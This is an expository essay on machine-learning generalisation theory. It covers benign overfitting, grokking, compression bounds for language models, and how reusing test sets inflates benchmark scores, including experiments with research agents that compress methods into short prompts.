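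They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All these models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, so label noise of variance σ² gives each prediction a variance of σ² times the sum of its squared weights. The effective number of parameters is the average of that sum over a chosen set of inputs, multiplied by n, the number of training labels. A predictor that copies the nearest training label has n effective parameters, and one that averages the ten nearest labels has n/10. When measured on test inputs, the effective number falls after the threshold, and test error plotted against it is U-shaped again.

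In the Gaussian example, multiplying the table's entries by 1,000 gives the effective number of parameters, which is about 111 for both the model with 100 features and the one with 10,000. This is a good reason not to equate size with complexity. The finding still matters to anyone choosing a model, though, because they can set the raw size in advance, and test error does peak and then fall as raw size grows. Some of the tidiness also comes from the choice of the new axis, which is itself a measure of variance. Curth and colleagues deliberately excluded deep networks, so their explanation is unproven for the case that made double descent famous.

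Their analysis suggests why statisticians took so long to notice the second descent. Classical statisticians often judged a fit by how well it predicts fresh labels at the training inputs. An interpolating model predicts the old label at each of those inputs, so its expected squared error is 2σ² however large the model gets, and the second descent can't appear.

### When the fitted noise is harmless

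In "benign overfitting", a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. This seems to need a few important directions for the signal and very many unimportant ones for the noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) formalised this idea in a theorem about the minimum-norm fit in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*.

The theorem depends on the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. Leave out the k strongest directions and define two effective ranks for the rest:

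r = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If all the remaining directions are equally strong, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few dominate, both are smaller. The theorem takes k to be the smallest number for which r is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. Provided that this k is small compared with n, the expected error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

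σ² (k/n + n/R)

The first term is the usual error from estimating k weights from n examples. The second is the error due to noise in the weak directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so the condition under which fitting the noise is harmless is necessary as well as sufficient.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and ten strong directions. With 100,000 equal weak directions, fitting the noise adds about (10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000)σ², or 0.02σ², to the prediction error. With only 2,000 weak directions, it adds about (0.01 + 0.5)σ², or 0.51σ². The smaller case is borderline because r is only twice n and the theorem doesn't specify b. If b is greater than 2, the formula doesn't apply, and the theorem instead implies that fitting the noise adds at least some constant fraction of σ².

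Every training label in this example contains noise, and the model fits all of it by giving tiny weights to a vast number of weak directions. On each training example, these small contributions add up to the correction needed to match the noisy label. A new input has unrelated values along those directions, so the contributions nearly cancel. The noise coordinates in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier worked the same way.

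For the fit to preserve the signal as well, the total variance divided by λ₁ should be small compared with n. If the strong directions have variance 1 and each of the 100,000 weak ones has variance 0.0001, the ratio is 20, well below n = 1,000. If each weak direction had variance 0.1, the ratio would be about 10,000, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee for the signal.

Interpolation therefore harms prediction when there are too few directions to spread the noise across. With as many equally strong directions as examples, the added error is at least a constant multiple of σ², however large the dataset. Interpolation is also harmful when the variances fall off quickly. Bartlett and colleagues show that with infinitely many directions whose variances fall like k^(−α) (ln(k + 1))^(−β), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β exceeds 1, so even variances proportional to 1/k²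 fall too quickly. They take this as a sign that benign overfitting arises most naturally in spaces with very many, but finitely many, dimensions.

*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that results can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs when the fit minimises a different norm, such as the sum of the absolute weights. The theorem also assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution. A shift that strengthened the weak directions would make the noise stored there affect predictions more.

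### Grokking

In the cases so far, training is finished once the model reaches zero training error. In grokking, a network fits its training data but performs badly on test data for a long time, and then with further training improves rapidly to near-perfect test accuracy. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022 for small tasks such as modular arithmetic, as *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) recounts.

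The regression with two weights can reproduce the delay. Suppose the true weights are (2, 1) and training starts from (0, 5), which already fits the single training example. On a new input (1, 3), the model predicts 15, while the right answer is 5. Weight decay shrinks all the weights at each step. Fitting the training example keeps the useful part of the weights, (2, 1), nearly constant, but the example doesn't constrain the remainder, (−2, 4), which slowly shrinks toward zero. If each step removes 0.1% of the remainder, a tenth of it is left after about 2,300 steps, and the prediction is then close to 6. Training error stays near zero throughout. With half the weight decay, reaching the same prediction would take twice as many steps.

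Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that overparameterised linear regression with weight decay can go through all these stages, and bounded the length of the delay. Because the choice of training settings can lengthen or remove the delay, they attribute grokking to particular training conditions rather than to an inherent defect of deep learning. In their experiments, the bounds also described the delay in nonlinear networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stronger weight decay reliably makes the improvement come sooner.

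Weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking, since *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses grokking without it. Near the interpolation threshold, a model may have learned the useful feature almost perfectly while its remaining fit to irrelevant features still lowers its test accuracy. In either case, training error is the same before and after the improvement, so the improvement can be detected only with held-out data.

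### From linear models to trained networks

The proofs above concern linear models, and their connection to neural networks is only partial. If a network is wide enough and starts from suitable random weights, training barely changes its internal features. The network then behaves approximately like linear regression on a huge fixed set of features, which theorists call the kernel or "lazy" regime. Even in this regime, Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply directly, because the network's features aren't built from independent components as the proof requires.

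Lazy networks are also poor learners. According to *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), a standard kernel of this type learns only the linear part of the target from about d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. It needs about d² examples to learn the quadratic part. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so d² is about 9.4 million, but the benchmark has only 50,000 training images. The result assumes evenly spread inputs, and real images are far from that, but the comparison suggests that practical networks succeed by learning features, which lazy networks don't do.

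Theorists have therefore tried to find the implicit bias of networks that do learn features. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, start from the step size η. On a loss surface with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so gradient descent can't settle where c exceeds 2/η. That rules out sharply curved solutions. For networks with one hidden layer, whether the restriction prevents memorisation turns out to depend on the data:

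- If the inputs lie in a few m-dimensional regions of a larger space, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the dimension of the larger space.
- If the inputs lie on a sphere, a network with at most n hidden units can fit any labels whatever at a point of low curvature, so stability offers no protection.

Liang and colleagues connect this with Zhang's finding that networks fit random noise images more easily than real ones. But the guarantee is numerically very weak, since even with m = 2, halving the bound requires 256 times as much data.

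In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) claim that one theory explains double descent, benign overfitting and grokking in networks whose features change during training. They track the network's outputs on the training set and separate the directions in which training reduced the loss from those in which it didn't. They prove that error left in the second group, the "reservoir", can't affect any test prediction. In one of their runs, the quantity that stays fixed in the lazy regime changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, and they could still predict the changes in test outputs from the changes in training outputs with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of about 16%.

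Litman and Guo's explanation of benign overfitting looks incomplete, though. The reservoir holds only error that training has not removed, so it is empty when a network fits every noisy label exactly. They therefore need a second argument for noise that the network has fitted, which is that random noise builds up more slowly than signal over many small training batches. This argument depends on an additional stability assumption.

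The experimental evidence for trained networks is mixed as well. Test error rose as Zhang and colleagues randomised more of the CIFAR-10 labels, partly because fewer correct labels remained, but also because the networks fitted the wrong ones. The overview essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes memorisation in networks as a local distortion, in which the model repeats a memorised example when the input is close to it and follows the general pattern elsewhere. Language models fit this description when they answer an altered version of a famous brainteaser with the memorised solution to the original. Memorising can even help. For example, a model that stores penguins as exceptions doesn't have to change its general idea of a bird to include them.

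*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally doesn't appear when developers scale up language models or vision transformers, and suggests that ordinary practices such as early stopping may be the reason.

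## Bounds based on compressed size, and language models that see their data once

The finite-class bound gives every model in a class the same penalty, ln|H|, however simple the trained model is. A weighted version of the bound gives a smaller penalty to models with a short description. A huge class then doesn't loosen the bound, as long as the trained model has a short description.

### From the size of the class to the length of a description

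Before looking at the training data, assign each model h a weight P(h), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. The ordinary union bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the models, while the weighted version gives each model the share δP(h). Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each model with its own share, and the shares still add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

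generalisation gap of h ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If all the weights equal 1/|H|, this is the old bound again.

File lengths provide a useful set of weights. Suppose we store each model h as a string of L(h) bits, and no model's string is the beginning of another's. Kraft's inequality then ensures that the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, so we can use them as the weights P(h). The penalty ln(1/P(h)) is then L(h) ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

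With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, a model compressed to 2 kilobytes (16,000 bits) has a gap of at most √((11,090 + 3)/100,000), or about 0.33. The 10-million-parameter network in the earlier calculation takes up 40 megabytes, so its bound was 47.

Unlike capacity measures, this bound can differ between networks of the same architecture trained on real and on random labels. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them nearly always needs a description at least that long. Its bound is then above 1, and therefore vacuous. The same architecture trained on true labels may have a much shorter description.

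Any real compression scheme gives a valid bound, provided it was fixed before anyone saw the data. A poorly chosen scheme makes the bound looser but still valid. The bound applies to the compressed model, so it doesn't cover the original if compression changes the predictions.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one model to a distribution Q over models. The penalty becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. If P gives equal weight to a thousand models that all predict well, spreading Q evenly over them instead of choosing one lowers the penalty by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, because we don't have to specify a single model. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites a compression bound from this family that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least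 95% probability.

### Guarantees for language models

The bounds above require a loss with an upper limit, but a language model's usual loss has none, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues therefore mixed each prediction with a small share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α) bits. Uniform guessing over the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

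Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so Lotfi and her co-authors counted whole documents as the independent samples. This made the sample size n much smaller, which required extreme compression. They trained versions of GPT-2 whose weights could move from a random starting point only along a small number of random directions. A random seed reproduces the starting point and the directions, so the file has to store only how far training moved the weights along each direction.

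The best bound for the version with 124 million parameters was 12.12 bits per token, and the compressed model it applied to had a measured loss of 10.53 on held-out text. That model was a poor language model and often wrote ungrammatical text. Ordinary training gave a much lower measured loss of 4.35, but a vacuous bound of 70.76.

To obtain bounds for better models, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens as samples in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each token to depend on the ones before it. Having billions of samples let them use ordinary quantisation, which stores each trained weight in a few bits. But the token-level bound only limits the expected loss when the next token is drawn afresh after contexts from the training text, not the loss on new contexts.

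The two methods respond differently to model size. These are their bounds for GPT-2 models, in bits per token:

| Parameters (millions, approximate) | Documents as samples, few trained directions | Tokens as samples, quantised weights |
|---|---|---|
| 124 | 12.12 | 7.61 |
| 355 | 11.96 | 8.50 |
| 774 | 12.10 | 10.47 |

The document-level bounds improve only slightly and unevenly. Lotfi and colleagues concluded from their experiments that larger models are more compressible, but these three figures alone would be weak evidence for that. The token-level bounds clearly loosen, because a file with a fixed number of bits per weight grows in proportion to the model.

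The bounds also worsened with model size for LLaMA2, a family of Meta models used in practice. At 2 bits per weight, the bounds on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens were 4.28 bits for 7 billion parameters, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion. The larger models generally had lower measured losses, but their larger penalties outweighed this. By a rough calculation, the square-root factor is about 0.06 for the smallest model and 0.20 for the largest, so if the loss can range over 18 bits, the penalties are about 1.1 and 3.6 bits.

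Even a loose bound can rule out simple explanations. Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from a table of what followed the last few tokens. The best Markov chain bound was 10.5 bits, with one token of context. With four tokens, the table became so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits. Quantised GPT-2 had a bound of 7.6 bits with its full context, so its guarantee reflects more than word frequencies and common pairs.

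### Do the bounds tighten with scale?

Developers usually increase the amount of training text along with the model. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. With b bits per parameter, N parameters and D tokens, the description length per token is approximately

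C = (N/D) b ln 2

which stays constant as N and D grow together. The bound on the loss, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), is

training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss added by quantisation

where Σ measures how widely the loss varies from token to token. The main improvement is that C ln V contains C itself, where the earlier bound had √C, and C is well below 1.

For 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is about 1/9. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the four added terms then total about 1.8 nats per token. Added to a training loss of about 2, they would give a bound of about 3.8 nats, which is far below the 11 nats of uniform guessing but almost twice the training loss.

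The bound was tested on Pythia, an open family of language models, quantised to 4 bits per parameter. Both the bound and the measured loss improved with model size. The two largest added terms, C ln V and √(2C), stayed the same, so the certified gap narrowed only because the smaller terms shrank. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, was excluded because it did not quantise properly.

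The gap can keep shrinking only if the description grows more slowly than the number of parameters. A model can be described without listing its weights by transmitting its training data, so that the receiver can repeat the training. This message is long because it includes every unpredictable detail of the text, even those the model learned nothing from. Finzi and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this unlearned detail and found that the remaining information grew roughly as the square root of model size. Their estimate doesn't correspond to a file that anyone could decode, so it supports the trend but doesn't prove a bound.

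*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a valid code that avoids most of the excess. Sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained "student" model and the same random seed. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of possible training batches. The sender also has a "teacher" model, which learns from real text, and uses it to pick a batch from the list so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the batch's number, and both copies of the student train on that batch. When student and teacher nearly agree, a batch early in the list usually suffices, so its number is short. The average message length per step is close to the KL divergence between the two models, measured in bits.

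The resulting bounds tighten with scale. On web text split into single characters, with 2 billion characters of data, the bound fell from 1.51 nats per character for a model with 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 for one with 247 million. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats. At 20 characters per parameter, the bound for the largest of these models was 0.26 nats above its measured training loss. The number of bits per parameter also fell as models grew, following a power law. If that continued, the certified gap would eventually vanish. However, the power law was fitted to just the five largest models in each series, none of them above about a billion parameters.

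The guarantee applies to the student, which learned from selected synthetic text, and not to the teacher or to a model trained in the usual way. Sending the message would also be impractical, because the time needed to find a suitable batch grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues calculated the code's length without running the search, which is enough because the bound requires only that the code exists.

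### Wilson's case that deep learning needs no new theory

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of all four of these papers on language models, argues that double descent and benign overfitting are not unique to neural networks and do not conflict with established theory. Bounds with weights P(h) had been available for decades, but he thinks researchers found these phenomena surprising because they relied on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

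Wilson's central idea is a "soft inductive bias", meaning a preference for simple solutions that doesn't rule out complicated ones. His standard example is a polynomial of high degree, trained with a penalty that increases with the power of each term:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

The penalty keeps the higher terms near zero when the data lie on a straight line, so the fit is a line, but the model uses those terms when the data are more complicated. Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial with unpenalised and penalised polynomials of degree 15 on three problems, using training sets of various sizes. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others throughout. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 can also fit pure noise exactly.

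On this view, the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues shows only that networks can represent complicated functions, not that they learn them when a simple one fits. Wilson also reproduced part of the experiment with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method. The Gaussian process fitted altered CIFAR-10 labels exactly and still classified test images reasonably well, though its accuracy fell steadily as more labels were wrong. On the same view, double descent occurs because models past the interpolation threshold all fit the training data about equally well, but the larger ones have shorter descriptions. A compression bound can therefore fall along with the test error.

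However, the bound takes the compressed size as given. It certifies a model after training has found it, and would still be valid, though vacuous, if training always found incompressible models. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem biased towards compressible solutions. One possible explanation he suggests is that "flat" solutions, whose weights can change slightly without raising the loss, fill an increasing share of the parameter space as models grow, so training is more likely to reach one. In support, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew random weights until some fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively with trained ones. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why trained models have low complexity.

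The reply seems right to me as a limit on the theory's reach, though it does not refute

Zhang and colleagues asked for a measure that separates a network trained on true labels from the same network trained on random ones, and description length does this. It does not explain why gradient descent arrives at short descriptions, which theories of implicit bias explain only for simple models.

Description length is also of little use for recognising when a model has fitted noise without harm. Suppose 15% of 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are wrong at random, and a network fits all of them. Specifying the errors takes about 54,000 bits, so the bound on the gap can hardly be lower than 61 points. But if the network gave the true class for every new image, the gap would be only 15 points, because 15% of the test labels would also be wrong. Showing that fitted noise is nearly harmless requires an argument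 about where the model stores it, such as Bartlett and colleagues' theorem for linear regression.

### One pass, repeated passes and memorisation

When a language model is trained in a single pass over its data, its loss on each batch, measured just before the weights are updated, is a loss on unseen text. The model was fixed before the batch was drawn, as with a fresh test set, so the training curve is also a running estimate of the source loss. Duplicated passages weaken this argument because the model may have already trained on an earlier copy.

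This is why single-pass pretraining leaves almost no generalisation gap. Finzi and colleagues describe the gap as extremely small compared with the other parts of the loss, which are the randomness of text and the model's failure to fit the training data. Their certified bound of 1.8 nats is therefore very loose, since practitioners already observe that the gap is tiny. The bound is more useful for explaining why the gap doesn't become the largest part of the loss as models grow.

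Repeated passes remove this protection because the model has already adjusted its weights to the text it is predicting. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for multiple passes over 100 million tokens. Training loss kept falling, but the complexity penalty rose faster, so the bound was lowest after about one pass. They read this as a prediction that training and test loss gradually diverge. An upper bound on test loss can rise while test loss itself is still falling, so the result doesn't show that a second pass makes test loss worse.

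Code length also limits how much a model can have memorised. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Morris and colleagues that puts capacity at about 4 bits per parameter, while the codes Qiu and colleagues compute for compute-optimal models come to roughly 1 bit per parameter. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that is 0.05 bits per token. Encoding the text takes about 2.9 bits per token at a loss of 2 nats, so such a model could have stored less than 2% of its training text, even if it had learned nothing else. With a billion parameters, it could still have stored about 350 million tokens, which is enough for word-for-word recall of many passages.

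Compressing a model also seems to remove memorised material first. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas, and others on random sequences of the same numbers. As they stored the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the structured ones.

### Models with equal loss can behave differently

These guarantees all concern next-token loss on the source distribution, and the token-level ones cover only contexts from the training text. They don't limit the shift gap or measure the quality of whole answers generated from the model's own earlier output. Post-training moves models further from what the bounds measure. For example, the chat versions of LLaMA2 had looser bounds than the originals, but developers didn't train them to continue web text better.

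Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that even a perfect next-token loss would leave important behaviour undetermined. They propose studying language models in the "saturation regime", where many different models reach the same minimum test loss.

In their experiment, a small Transformer learned strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules define these strings: the counts must match, and no a may follow a b. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training or test data, and how the model continues it does not affect the loss. The model could still follow the first rule by adding two b's. It completed such prompts with matching counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. Two other models, trained with additional helpful or misleading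 examples, reached the same test loss but had very different success rates.

Real language models give every string some probability, so the case of impossible prompts is idealised. Reizinger and colleagues therefore also consider very rare prompts. They take a model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt, then change its answers only after long, very rare prompts. The altered model fails at the task, but the KL divergence between the two models' predictions can be made arbitrarily small because such prompts contribute almost nothing to the average. Models with similar predictions can also perform differently after fine-tuning. In an experiment they cite, researchers embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its predictions, and accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10% depending on the solution from which training had started.

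These examples prove that models with equal loss can behave differently, but not that they usually do. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, Lotfi and colleagues found a correlation of 97.9% between an approximation of the loss they bound and average accuracy on other tasks. But these models had similar designs and training data, and the larger ones had lower loss, so the result can't show how well loss would predict the behaviour of models that differ in other ways.

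## What repeated use of a test set does to its scores

Once developers use a test set to choose a model, the chosen model's score on that set is no longer an unbiased estimate of its source error, because part of its lead over the other models is luck on those particular items. If twenty models all have a true error of 6% and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will typically show an error of about 4.6% on 1,000 test items. The test-reuse gap is then about 1.4 points, even though no model trained on the test set.

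Adaptive overfitting is the test-reuse gap that builds up when people use earlier scores to decide what to try next. In theory it can be far larger than the bias from picking the best of a fixed list of models, but researchers have mostly found little of it on the benchmarks they have checked.

### The worst case

If developers fix k = 1,000 models before seeing any score on a test set of n = 50,000 items, as large as the one most researchers use for ImageNet, the finite-class bound applies with k in place of |H|. The largest error among the k scores is then of order √(ln k / 2n), or about 0.8 percentage points. Adding the margin for 95% confidence raises it to 1.0.

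The calculation changes if each model may depend on earlier scores, because the bound has to cover every model the developer might have tried. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count the possible models for a developer who follows a fixed rule. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so the second model can be any of n + 1 models, the third any of (n + 1)², and the last of k models any of (n + 1)^(k−1). With 1,000 models and 50,000 items, the logarithm of that last number is about 10,800, and the finite-class bound rises to 33 points. Sharper arguments give a worst case of order √(k/n), which is 14 points before constant factors.

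An attack on a yes-or-no benchmark shows that a bias about this large is possible. The attacker submits 999 sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, inverts those that score below it, and then submits a majority vote of all 999. After the inversions, each set agrees with the correct labels on these items slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages. By a rough calculation, the vote scores about 54.5%, although its accuracy on new items is still 50%. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores. Mania and colleagues point out that the strategy resembles the common practice of combining a team's best-scoring models.

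### Leaderboards that reveal less

One defence is to limit what each score reveals. When an analyst asks for a model's score on the held-out data, the reusable holdout (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) returns the training score if the two scores are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which hides the effect of any single item. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) puts the worst-case bias of such methods at roughly k^(1/4)/√n. In the running example that is 2.5 points instead of 14, again before constant factors.

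Blum and Hardt's Ladder, also from 2015, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. The voting attack fails against it because nearly all the random submissions get no new score. For k submissions and n test examples, the upper bound on the Ladder's error grows only with a power of ln k, but it shrinks with the cube root of n instead of the square root. The Ladder is therefore useful mainly when there are very many submissions.

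Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, analyse a stricter version that reports only whether each submission improved. After 1,000 submissions with 20 improvements, the developer knows nothing about the test set except which 20 submissions improved. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are (999 choose 19) possible histories, and the logarithm of that number is about 92. The finite-class bound for 50,000 items is then about 3.1 points, compared with 33 when the developer sees exact scores.

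Feldman and colleagues note that most benchmarks and competitions still report exact scores. If reusing a test set typically distorted scores as much as it can in the worst case, many of those scores would be useless by now.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the procedures used to create the originals, which researchers had been tuning models against for almost a decade. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two members of the team labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered candidate images from Flickr, paid online workers to check them, and kept 10,000.

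Every model did worse on the new images. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model (PyramidNet with AutoAugment) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best model (PNASNet) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
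| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

If reuse had caused the drops, later models should have lost the most, since their designers had more earlier scores to learn from. Progress on the old test set would then have shrunk on the new one. In fact the ranking hardly changed, and progress grew. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was about 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points, so an improvement from 90% to 95% on the old images went with one from about 79% to 88% on the new ones. For ImageNet the slope was 1.11. (Straight lines like these also appear under many larger shifts.)

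The comparison doesn't rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could have inflated all scores by a similar amount without changing the ranking. A slope above 1 could also mask a modest test-reuse gap that grew over the years, because harder images tend to spread strong models further apart.

Recht and colleagues' other evidence for a shift comes from how they chose the images. At least ten workers saw each ImageNet candidate, and the share who accepted it as an example of its class is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest selection frequencies and 11.8 points lower on the set whose frequencies they had matched to the original. This seemingly minor choice in data cleaning changed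 accuracy by about 14 points, even though all the images were correctly labelled.

That makes a shift of the observed size plausible, but it does not identify the shift. The matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original, so by this measure it should have been no harder. Recht and colleagues could not say what made the new images more difficult. In a small test using the CIFAR-10 images that models most often misclassified, people did about equally well on the old and new ones.

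### Competitions and deliberate test-set tuning

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. Entrants repeatedly check their progress on one held-out set, which determines the public ranking. The organisers use a second set only once, to determine the final ranking. When they create both sets by splitting one dataset at random, distribution shift cannot explain a difference between the two scores. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the rankings in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, across different kinds of data and model.

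In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the gain from deliberately breaking the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. In each run of the experiment, they trained 30 models with randomly drawn hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size and the length of training. They selected the model with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is held-out data meant for such choices, and the model with the highest accuracy on the test set. They did 30 runs for each combination of eight model designs and five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

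On CIFAR-10, choosing the best model on the test set raised its test accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and in nearly half of the runs both methods chose the same model. On MRPC, a small benchmark for recognising paraphrases, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. When every design was selected on the test set, the rankings stayed almost the same. On two benchmarks, one pair of adjacent designs with nearly equal accuracy swapped ranks.

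Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. This seems too relaxed for small benchmarks, because the rankings hold only if everyone tunes on the test set. On MRPC, BERT-base came seventh of eight with 82.3% when tuned on validation data. Tuning on the test set raised its score to 83.8%, enough to pass two higher-ranked models tuned on validation data. The experiment also used random search, which ignores earlier scores, so it doesn't test the adaptive part of adaptive overfitting. And it covers a single search, whereas a popular benchmark accumulates years of choices by many teams.

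### Why the worst case has not happened

Mania and colleagues think the similarity between models partly explains why reusing a test set inflates scores less than expected. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the figure would have been 62%. The union bound doesn't account for this overlap, so it overstates the chance that one of many similar models gets a lucky score.

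By the ordinary union bound, 50,000 items are enough to measure about 257,000 models of typical ImageNet accuracy to within one percentage point, if developers choose the models in advance. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. When developers use earlier results to choose models, however, the theorem requires similarity among all the models they might have tried, and Mania and colleagues could measure it only among models that somebody had built. They did find high similarity in an automated search that used earlier results, where pairs of CIFAR-10 models agreed on about 97.5% of images.

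Feldman and colleagues argue that test sets with more classes are harder to overfit, because learning that a guess is wrong reveals the label when there are two classes but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000. They prove that with m classes, an attacker who knows nothing about the labels needs at least on the order of m times as many submissions to reach the same bias as with two classes. Real attackers know more, so Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet using a good existing model. Their best attack chose only between the model's two most likely classes for each image and concentrated on images the model was uncertain about. It raised the score by about 3 points with 5,000 submissions.

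This explanation can't be complete, because reused test sets have also remained reliable on two-class problems. Bertran and colleagues found small gaps in predicting whether a person's income exceeds a threshold and in judging whether a film review is positive.

They favour the more general explanation that successful methods have short descriptions. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final method can usually be described by a brief list of familiar choices. If another expert could rebuild the model from that list and the training data, only the list can carry information about the test set. Compression bounds for trained networks use the same reasoning, but here the description covers only what the researcher learned from the test set, not what the network learned from its training data.

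### Research agents as a test of the explanation

A new copy of an AI agent has no memory of the previous run, whereas a human expert can't forget what the field has learned from a benchmark. Bertran and colleagues used this difference to test their explanation with agents built on Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. An "explorer" agent wrote training code, trained models and saw their scores on a validation set, which stood in for the reused test set. Another agent compressed the explorer's method into a short prompt. A "reproducer" agent then received only that prompt and the training data. A third set of data, hidden from all the agents, served as the fresh test.

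The experiment covered eight tasks, from census data to image generation and language modelling. The explorers' scores on the reused and hidden data stayed close, even in runs of several hundred attempts. With 32-token prompts, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new best score. In the language-modelling task, a 16-token prompt preserved the explorer's performance even though the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices. An 8-token prompt left out details such as the batch size, and performance fell sharply. With an empty prompt, reproducers matched only the explorer's first attempt.

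The formal guarantee for these prompts is weak because it counts every possible string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the bound for a 32-token prompt is about 20 points. The one-bit leaderboard, which reports only whether each attempt was an improvement, gives much tighter bounds. On the five classification tasks, they were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points. Explorers that used it did as well as those given exact scores, or slightly better.

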